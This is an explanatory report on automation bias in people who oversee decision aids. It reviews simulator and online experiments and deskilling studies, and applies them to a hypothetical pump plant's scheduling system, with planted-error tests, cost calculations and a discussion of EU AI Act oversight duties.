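The most detailed evidence on how people come to follow wrong advice comes from an older paper, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). It reports two experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on. Participants had to work out the cause from tank levels, flow readings and graphs, order the right repair, and keep the affected system stable by hand for the minute the repair took. As side tasks, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

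In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three groups worked by hand in the first and last blocks and had one of three aids in between. The aids correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row, then misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

| Group | What the aid did | Students who got the extra fault wrong |
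|---|---|---|
| Manual | No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Analysis | Named the fault | 6 of 14 |
| Recommendation | Named the fault and listed the steps to take | 7 of 14 |
| Action | Named the fault, listed the steps and carried them out once the student confirmed | 5 of 14 |

While the aids worked, students who had one diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91 percent of faults for students without one. The action group was the fastest, identifying faults in 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 in the other two aided groups. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, so students in the action group were faster because they accepted it sooner.

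The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong one. The differences between the three aids were not significant. Each group had 14 students, and the best and worst results differed by two students. A system that leaves the choice of action to the manager may therefore not protect her from a wrong analysis.

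Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who noticed the mistake spent more time than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no more than they had on correct diagnoses.

In the last block, everyone had to work by hand again. The students who had used an aid still diagnosed faults as well as before. The analysis and recommendation groups had also become better at keeping the oxygen level in range during faults, because they had kept doing this themselves. The action group had become slightly worse at it after only two hours, but had lost skill only in the step that the aid had taken over. The result fits the lumberjack effect, but the boundary here lies between choosing an action and carrying it out, whereas Wickens and colleagues place it between analysis and choice.

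### How the bias changed with experience

The second experiment tested whether people become more careless the longer an aid works well, and whether seeing it fail makes them more careful. Another 88 engineering students used the most automated aid. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start, and all received one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis.

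| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| A failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An early failure cut the errors from 9 in 44 to 2 in 44. Manzey and colleagues report this as significant (*p* < 0.03), but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a *p* of about 0.05. Contrary to their expectation, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make the error more common. But the longest run lasted two hours, so the experiment can't show whether the error becomes more common when a manager has had good schedules for years.

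Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students did not check less as their trust returned. Those who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. A trust questionnaire would therefore have been a poor measure of how carefully they worked.

As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

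### Checking emissions figures in company reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a much larger experiment as evidence that people correct an AI's errors less often when correcting takes extra effort. The report's summary is accurate but leaves out half of the result. In that experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct one.

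Having to enter a correction made participants more inclined to accept any figure, because it was extra work. They let more wrong figures through and rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for those who did not have to enter one, but there was no effect on accuracy in a model that allowed for other differences between participants.

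If accepting a plan on the pump plant's override screen takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a reason and building a new schedule, the manager will probably reject fewer plans, both good and bad. Where the system is right nine times out of ten, that could improve the results, but the harm would outweigh the benefit if a single missed error can stop a production line.

Participants with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors, and the sceptics were more accurate. But the test favoured scepticism, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Rejecting all seven would have scored 57 percent, and accepting them all 43 percent. In a plant where 90 percent of the recommendations are right, the same sceptics might do worse than their colleagues.

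Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 percent of those that required them to understand the reporting rules, so a test that reports only one catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Offering the most accurate tenth of participants a £0.75 bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because the bonus was small or because people were already doing their best.

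### Trust, effort, attention and the cost of checking

Researchers disagree about why people follow wrong advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) contrasts the view that people use the system's answer as a shortcut to save mental effort with the view that they trust the system more than its record justifies. The paper also distinguishes weak automation bias, where someone does not look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where someone knows about the evidence and defers to the system anyway.

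Their proposals are mainly meant to counter the strong kind, which may be rare. Only one of the 11 errors in the second simulator experiment fits it. The students who looked at the readings without taking them in are an in-between case. They may have done this because they trusted the aid, or because paying attention is tiring.

Divided attention may also explain some of the bias, since the students had two side tasks. But it can't be the whole explanation. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite an earlier review that also found the bias in people with only one task and linked it to how hard the system's output was to verify. The simulator experiments support this link. Students made 98 percent of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91 percent when they also had to operate the controls to rule out another fault. The action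 group did less of this hardest checking than the other two groups.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. They name several interacting causes of automation bias, including professional expertise, knowledge of AI, how trust develops over time and the work of verification. In their view, explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among inexperienced staff. They think the most promising remedy is to get people to verify the output themselves. Their search terms selected studies about bias and over-reliance, so the review is more useful for understanding the causes of automation bias than for estimating how common it is.

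### From students to production managers

None of the participants in these experiments managed a plant, and none of the systems was semantic. The findings most likely to carry over to industrial management are the three that appeared in several kinds of work. People with relevant training follow some wrong advice they could have rejected, telling them to be careful does not prevent this, and they check less thoroughly when checking is harder. In a 1992 flight simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75 percent of pilots followed an automated checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

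The size of the effect is probably different for production managers, who usually have more time than the students and some private information. But managers also get less feedback than the students, who soon learned that a repair was wrong because the simulator's alarm stayed on. It is unknown whether a reasoner's justification makes managers check more or only gives them more text to skim.

### Planting wrong recommendations

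A company can measure automation bias among its managers by giving them recommendations it knows are wrong. This is safest in a simulator or with a set of past breakdowns, where no decision reaches the shop floor.

1. Engineers collect past breakdowns and agree on which plans would have been acceptable. Each case includes everything a manager could have consulted at the time, such as the shift plan, the mechanic's notes and the customer's messages.
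2. They plant errors that the system could really make. It might rely on an old shift plan, lack a rule about tolerances or assume that the truck leaves at midnight. The case must contain evidence against the recommendation. If nobody recorded the broken clamp on M7, accepting M7 is not automation bias.
3. They add cases in which the system raises no alarm, although the measurements show that M9 is drifting out of tolerance.
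4. A program decides at random which cases each manager sees without any advice, which with advice from the start, and which with advice only after she has entered her own plan.
5. The program logs her plans, her final decision, the time she took and the records she opened. After some of the planted errors, it asks her what those records showed.
6. The engineers go through the errors with her at the end.

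The random assignment in step 4 is necessary because asking managers for a plan in advance may itself reduce the bias. If the company asked every time, it would measure how managers behave in the test rather than in their normal work. The cases without advice show how often managers make mistakes on their own, as one of the 14 students without an aid did.

The questions in step 5 help find the cause. If the manager accepted M7 without opening its inspection record, the record should probably be on the main screen. If she opened it but can't remember what it said, she may be handling too many recommendations in one sitting. If she remembers that the spindle was in pieces, the engineers need to ask why she accepted the recommendation anyway. She may trust the system too much, or the company may have made it too difficult to reject the system's advice.

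A plant can also test managers during their normal work by inserting wrong recommendations into their usual queue. A program intercepts the manager's decision on each one before it changes a schedule or sends an order, then shows her the correct version. This is suitable only where a few minutes' delay does no harm. Managers should know that such tests take place, but not when. A manager might mistake a real bad recommendation for a test and expect the program to stop it, so the company has to insist that managers treat every case as real. If the company used the scores to set pay, managers would have a reason to reject anything that looked slightly odd.

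The share of planted errors is a compromise. If half of the recommendations are wrong, managers will soon notice and become more alert than usual. If only one in ten is wrong, 40 planted errors require 400 cases, which take more than 33 hours at five minutes each.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the managers correct 12 of the 40 planted errors, a catch rate of 0.30. The break-even rate is slightly lower, at 0.27, if the system is right 90 percent of the time and managers keep 97 percent of its correct recommendations. But the 95 percent confidence interval for 12 out of 40 runs from about 0.18 to 0.45, so the test can't show whether the managers' reviews lead to more right decisions than using the system alone.

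The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. For a rate near 0.30, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of planted errors. With 320 errors, it is about 0.05. Even that would not be enough here, because an interval from 0.25 to 0.35 still includes 0.27. To tell 0.30 from 0.27, the plant would need a margin of 0.03, or about 900 planted errors.

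The keep rate is also uncertain. If managers accept 349 of 360 correct recommendations, the true keep rate could plausibly lie between about 94.6 and 98.3 percent, which would put the break-even catch rate between 0.15 and 0.49. The true intervals are even wider if a few managers supply all the cases, because 40 decisions by one careless person are weak evidence about her colleagues.

A test with 40 errors can still show whether managers' reviews save more than they cost. With the costs assumed earlier for the pump plant, €4,000 for a missed error and €500 for a spoiled plan, the reviews break even if managers catch about 5 percent of the errors. At the lowest plausible keep rate, they break even at about 7 percent. The whole interval for the catch rate, 18 to 45 percent, is above that, so on these figures the plant should keep the reviews. It should also find out why managers miss most of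 the errors.

### Remedies and their costs

The table compares five ways to reduce automation bias in the pump plant. The costs are rough estimates for 1,000 recommendations and five managers, at €60 per hour of a manager's time.

| Remedy | In the pump plant | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on failures | Each manager spends two hours on past cases, some with wrong recommendations | One simulator experiment with students | €600 |
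| Judging before seeing the advice | She spends three minutes entering her own plan | Laboratory research outside industry | €3,000 |
| Accountability for results | She explains 20 of the plans, chosen at random, for ten minutes each | One experiment, though an older study is more sceptical | €200 |
| Reflection machine | She spends a minute answering a question about the plan | Mostly a proposal | €1,000 |
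| Defeaters | The screen shows evidence against a quarter of the plans, which takes her two minutes each time to consider | A proposal | €500, plus the programming |

Training on failures has the most direct evidence and costs little. Trainees need to see the system fail, because a warning alone may not be enough. Many students in the simulator had been warned and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Trainees probably also need to find out that the system failed. Beck's online workers behaved much the same whether their first three figures had all been right or all wrong, perhaps because many of them never noticed the errors. In the simulator, the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair, so students could tell that it had failed. Nobody has tested whether the effect lasts for months, so a plant would do well to repeat the training each year with errors from its own log.

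Having people judge before they see the recommendation is more expensive, and the evidence for it is less direct. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for security flaws in software, summarises earlier research as showing that people rely less on bad advice when they have to decide before they see it. Deciding first does not eliminate the problem, since the pathologists had judged every image beforehand and still abandoned 38 correct answers. However, they had made those judgements two weeks earlier and may have forgotten them. A plant could require an initial plan only where an error would be expensive. If this applied to a tenth of all recommendations, the cost would fall to €300.

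Whether accountability helps depends largely on what managers are accountable for. In an experiment by Skitka and her co-authors, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, people followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer problems when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for only one part of the work. A production manager should therefore have to explain the cost and lateness of her plans, whether or not she followed the system. If she has to justify only her overrides, it is safer for her to agree with the system.

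A reflection machine is a program that asks questions about a recommendation without giving an answer of its own. For M7, it might ask, "What could have changed on this machine since Monday's inspection?" Jovchevski and his co-authors argue that such questions make people think before they defer. They concede that answering can become routine and that the method does not suit decisions that people must make within seconds. A manager who sees the same question 20 times a week will probably soon type "nothing" without thinking. Asking only when a fact is old or a plan is expensive would save time and keep answering from becoming a habit.

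A system can display defeaters, which are pieces of evidence against its own recommendation. A rebutting defeater supports a different answer, while an undercutting one casts doubt on the data. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias. In a semantic system, undercutting defeaters may be more useful. If the graph had shown that M7 was out of service, the reasoner would not have recommended M7. But the system can warn that the inspection entry is 18 hours old. To find rebutting evidence, it would have to search outside the rules, for example in the mechanic's notes.

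Too many warnings would make managers ignore them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a warning appears for 70 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the right ones. The manager would then see 70 justified warnings and 180 false ones. With 72 percent of the warnings false, she might stop reading any of them.

Any of these remedies can also lead managers to reject good advice. Suppose training raises the catch rate from 30 to 45 percent but lowers the keep rate from 97 to 95 percent. Over 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, the managers correct 15 more errors and spoil 18 more good plans. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the training makes the plant's decisions slightly worse. If a missed error costs €4,000 and a spoiled plan €500, the same training would save €51,000. Manzey and colleagues report that an early failure made students check more, but they do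 not report whether it made them reject more correct diagnoses.

The training cases should therefore include correct recommendations that look wrong, such as an unusual plan that is in fact the cheapest. To measure the effect on both rates, the plant can train a random half of its managers and then test all of them. It would need about 160 planted errors in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30 to 45 percent. Detecting the fall in the keep rate from 97 to 95 percent would take about 1,500 correct recommendations in each half. Few plants have that many cases, so several sites may have to run the test together.

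## Keeping the model, the managers' skills and responsibility in order

A plant's decisions can be worse two years after it builds a sound model, chooses sensible levels of automation and tests its managers. By then the model has not been updated to match changes in the plant, and the managers have had little practice at planning and approve the system's recommendations as a matter of routine. These problems all show up in the records, often before they cause an expensive mistake.

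### When the plant changes and the model does not

Suppose the mechanic fits M9 with a new gearbox, and the machine now runs 15 percent slower. He tells the shift leader, but nobody updates the graph. The system keeps recommending M9, and the plans that use it finish late.

Errors in the model usually show up first in the override log. If managers give "M9 is slower than this" as their reason four times in three weeks, the model probably overstates M9's speed, and the managers have been correcting it by hand. Another sign is a growing number of model entries that nobody has confirmed since their review date.

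The best response is to give every rule and every type of fact a named owner, and to tell the owner when something changes. The pump plant might use a list like this:

| Change in the plant | Who reports it | What the owner checks |
|---|---|---|
| New or rebuilt machine | Mechanic | Speed, tolerance and number of axes |
| New operator or expired certificate | Shift leader | Who can run which machine, and when |
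| New supplier contract | Purchasing | Prices, delivery times and return terms |
| New product | Engineering | Whether the existing classes and rules cover it |

People forget to report changes, so it helps to build the report into a form they already use. For example, the repair form could require the mechanic to tick "speed changed" or "speed unchanged" before closing a job.

The plant should also keep every version of the rules, with its date, author and reason, and log which version produced each recommendation. For each fact, it should record both when the fact became true and when somebody entered it. If Ines fell ill at 6:00 and the shift leader entered it at 9:15, the engineers can later see why the system still recommended M7 at 8:00. Without both times, they might blame the rule or the manager.

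Before a new version goes live, a program can run the old and new rules on 50 past breakdowns and list the cases where the options differ. An owner who has lowered M9's speed should expect changes only in cases where M9 was an option. If the options also change for a breakdown that M9 could not have helped with, the edit had an unintended effect.

### Research on upkeep

Fenz acknowledged in 2020 that he had not solved how a group of people could maintain such an ontology together, though parts of an answer already existed. *Collaborative decision support and documentation in chemical safety with KnowSEC* describes how the German Environment Agency's system keeps the knowledge behind each assessment in a wiki, where people can develop it directly. The system's modules also reuse one another's conclusions. For example, the module that decides whether a substance is persistent, bioaccumulative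 and toxic draws on separate modules for those three properties. This saves work, but an error in the persistence module also affects the combined assessment, so the persistence module's owner needs to know who relies on it.

More recently, the French cheesemakers have solved this by meeting monthly to discuss new ratings. The meetings work because the group is small and its members make the same cheese.

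Other researchers want the model to change with the process. In *A Semantic Framework to address the Evolution of Semantic Models*, Giustozzi, Saunier and Zanni-Merk combine live sensor readings with facts about a machine's surroundings to detect situations that may lead to a failure. Their method then arranges these situations in a lattice that shows which ones can follow from the present one and helps an expert choose a correction.

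This keeps the description of a machine's current state up to date, but somebody still has to define the situations. Melinda Hodkiewicz and Caitlin Woods, who reviewed the paper in 2022, understood that engineers would have to add new rules by hand. They reported that plants have set up their monitoring machine by machine over decades, and that the rules and limits are now hard to track. They also asked what the system reports when a sensor goes offline, since "not detected" would then look like a sign that nothing is wrong. The journal asked for a major revision of this version, so the method is best treated as a proposal. Even with it, someone would still have had to add the information about M9's gearbox to the graph.

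A 2026 study in the *Journal of Industrial Information Integration* examined when such systems help or destabilise a manufacturer's decisions, using a statistical model (n = 82) and 398 coded statements from surveys and interviews. AI-driven analytics were associated with better decisions. Human expertise and data governance (the rules for who looks after which data) were associated with worse decisions where information systems were fragmented. Respondents cited data with inconsistent meanings, lost metadata, old machines and manual data handling.

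Companies with the worst data may depend most on experienced staff to repair it, and that alone would produce the negative association. The sample is also small, so the results don't justify concluding that a plant needs fewer experts or looser rules. The interviews do support the modest advice to agree on what "available" means before buying more analysis.

### Managers lose practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of the job as possible. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the difficult ones, and have to take over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, and people learn about a process by controlling it and seeing the results, so automation leaves operators less prepared for the work they still have to do.

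Checking the computer's decisions is also difficult. Nobody can watch a screen attentively for hours when almost nothing happens on it. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, the operator can judge only whether its decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant still use skills they learned before automation, which later operators will not have. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

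Two recent studies measured effects of this kind, though not in managers. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the aid, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers compared different patients from different months, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

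The doctors' work has little in common with industrial management. A doctor searches moving images for something small and has seconds to notice it, while a manager spends half an hour combining facts about machines, people and customers. A plant therefore cannot infer anything about its own managers from the size of the drop. The study does show that a loss can appear within months in people with long experience.

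In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software developers a task with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The assistant group learned less rather than losing skills they already had, which fits Bainbridge's worry about successors. Programming is a different job, but a first-year planner at the pump plant who approves schedules before she has ever built one is in a roughly similar position.

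A plant can check whether managers are losing skill by reviewing the plans they write without the system's advice. If engineers judged 17 of 20 such plans workable last year and 12 of 20 this year, the managers may be losing their skill, though the difference could also be chance. The time each plan takes is also worth recording, because a manager who needs two hours for a plan that used to take 40 minutes has lost some skill even if the plan still works.

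Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. For managers, practising on past breakdowns is enough. If each of five managers spends 30 minutes a week planning the response to a past breakdown without the system, and then compares her plan with the best known one, the practice takes about 11 hours a month in total and costs about €650 at €60 an hour.

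Managers must keep the ability to tell that a crew will never get through six changeovers in one shift, because that judgement is why the plant asks them to approve plans. They can lose the skill of adding up machine hours in their heads, as long as a spreadsheet will do it when the server is down.

### Who answers for an approved plan

When approval becomes routine, managers spend less time on each plan and stop opening the records behind it. Suppose they averaged three minutes and two records per plan in January, but 20 seconds and no records in September. They may just have become faster at recognising a good plan. The plant can check this with the planted errors described earlier. If the managers still catch as many as in January, their speed is harmless.

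A manager can check a plan only if she has the time, the information and the authority to refuse it. If managers catch fewer errors, telling them to be more careful will not help when any of these is missing.

A manager who receives 45 plans per shift and needs five minutes to check each one would need three hours and 45 minutes. If she has one hour, she can check 12, and her name will also be on 33 plans that she approved without checking.

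Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar distinction. They associate negligence with following a system without looking at the available evidence, but they don't count errors that result from an unreasonable workload as automation bias. They discuss reports of military analysts who approved computer-generated targets within seconds. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the fault lay in wrongful use of the system, and automation bias cannot explain the deaths. The argument also applies to a pump plant, where far less is at stake. Whoever set the number of plans per shift should be responsible for the 33 that nobody could check.

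Whether the manager is responsible for approving M7 with a broken clamp depends on the information available to her. If the screen listed the clamp as broken and she had time to read this before approving M7, the mistake is hers. If the mechanic never recorded the fault, she could not have known about it. If he recorded it only in his notes, her responsibility depends on whether anyone could expect her to read them for every plan.

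Authority is harder to judge from a log, though some signs that managers lack it are fairly clear. They may have to justify every override to a director but none of their approvals, or the director may reverse most of their overrides. These managers can object to a plan but cannot really refuse it, so the director should sign for the result.

It is sensible to write down who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Rule owners are responsible for their rules, departments for their data, and managers for what they could see and had time to consider. The director is responsible for the workload and for what happens to people who say no. This division applies only inside the company, and a court may divide legal liability differently.

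### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions law for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, who uses it. A plant that builds a system for its own use is usually both. The Act can cover semantic systems as well as machine learning. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among AI technologies.

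Article 14 is mainly about design. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for people's decisions.

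Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, and the Omnibus left it unchanged. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements do not include time, but a manager with 80 seconds per plan arguably lacks the necessary support. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

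Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy on its own, since many students in the life-support simulator followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can display a warning, but it does not control how many plans a manager must approve per shift.

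Both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure and managing workers. For AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, the date is 2 August 2028. These dates replaced an earlier general date of 2 August 2026, largely because the technical standards were late. The Omnibus, which made the change, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

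A high-risk system already in use before its compliance date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. It is unclear when a year of small changes to a semantic system's rules adds up to a significant change, so the version history may have legal value.

The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act under which Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements, including those on human oversight, to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These could matter for software that stops an overheating spindle before it injures someone, but not for software that orders a replacement.

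### Which industrial systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for the Annex III uses. The table applies them to industry. The last two rows are inferences from the same criteria.

| Use | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring water pressure for a drinking-water supplier that the state has designated as critical | Yes | The system directly protects the network |
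| Predicting maintenance for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No | The pipeline stays safe if the prediction fails |
| Giving out shifts according to punctuality, declined shifts and ratings | Yes | The system allocates work by individual behaviour |
| Assigning operators by availability and required certificates | No | The criteria are neutral and come from the job |
| Reordering coolant filters | No | The system optimises stock and assesses no one |
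| Moving housings from M4 to M7 | No | The same, unless a failure would endanger someone |

In critical infrastructure, a system belongs to the class only if it performs a safety function and an EU country has formally identified the company using it as a critical entity. The pump plant does not qualify merely because it supplies a waterworks. The draft is less clear about maintenance. It counts detecting worn parts as a safety function if skipping the repair could directly lead to physical harm, yet it places predictive maintenance of roads and gas pipelines outside the class. The difference seems to be whether other safeguards would prevent the harm.

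The European Commission states that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement, so adding an approval button would not change the shift scheduler's classification. Systems for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as collecting attendance records into a monthly report, are exempt unless they profile people.

Scheduling tools can move into the high-risk class through small changes. Matching Ines to M7 because she has the certificate and works the late shift should be fine. If somebody later adds her scrap rate so that the fastest and most accurate operators get the best jobs, the system is allocating tasks by individual performance. Overtime is a doubtful case because working time is a term of employment. A company whose software decides who works nights should take legal advice.

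Because managers are workers too, a system that calculates each manager's keep and catch rates and reports them to her director may count as monitoring her performance. The draft treats a system as outside the class if it supports workers and gives feedback only to them. The plant can therefore show each manager her own rates and give the director only the totals, which also removes a reason for managers to game the tests.

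The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission notes in the draft that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Like any company that uses AI, the pump plant must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of it, whatever the class of its system. The Omnibus made clear that companies need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

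### A monthly review of the scheduling system

In September, the pump plant's scheduling system made 400 recommendations, and managers had to approve each one. Of these, 300 were small moves of work between machines that anyone could undo before the shift began. The other 100 involved overtime or the contract shop. At the end of the month, engineers judged the recommendations and overrides by a definition of "right" they had set in advance. They had to estimate the results of rejected plans.

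| | Small changes | Overtime or contract shop |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations | 6 | 10 |
| Overrides | 20 | 16 |
| – that corrected a wrong recommendation | 3 | 6 |
| – that spoiled a right one | 9 | 4 |
| – that made no difference | 8 | 6 |
| Planted errors caught | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Average review time | 15 seconds | 4 minutes |

For small changes, suppose that a wrong recommendation costs €100 and overriding a correct one costs €50. The managers' corrections then saved €300, but their unnecessary overrides cost €450 and their time cost €75, so the plant would have been €225 better off without the reviews. The managers also caught only a small share of the planted errors, which is a further sign that they hardly look at these plans.

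This result points towards more automation. The system could make small changes automatically at the start of each shift unless a manager stops it. But with only six errors in 300, the true error rate could be from about 1 to 4 percent. The plant therefore raises the level of automation only after three such months in a row, which would narrow the range to roughly 1 to 3 percent. Even then, it sends a random tenth of the small changes for approval so it can keep comparing the two arrangements.

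Reviewing plans for overtime and outside work clearly saves more than it costs. If a missed error costs €4,000 and a spoiled plan €500, the managers saved €24,000 by catching errors, lost €2,000 by spoiling plans and spent €400 worth of time on the reviews. So approval stays compulsory for these plans.

The engineers also look at where the errors came from. Twelve of the 100 larger plans used M9, and five of those were wrong, all after 3 September. The owner of M9's data finds no check after the gearbox change. The plant immediately lowers the level of automation for M9, so the system still lists options that use M9 but no longer recommends them. It restores the recommendations once the owner has entered the new speed, the replay of past breakdowns gives sensible results, and engineers have found at most one error in the next 20 plans for M9.

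When managers catch fewer planted errors, the plant may need either to automate more or to strengthen their review. If they caught only 3 of 20 among the larger plans, the plant should give them fewer plans per shift or have them enter their own plan first. It should not let the system act alone, because one in ten of its recommendations would still be wrong, and each of those would cost €4,000. If an automatic change endangers someone or costs more than €10,000, the plant goes back to requiring approval for that kind of change the same day, without waiting for the monthly review.
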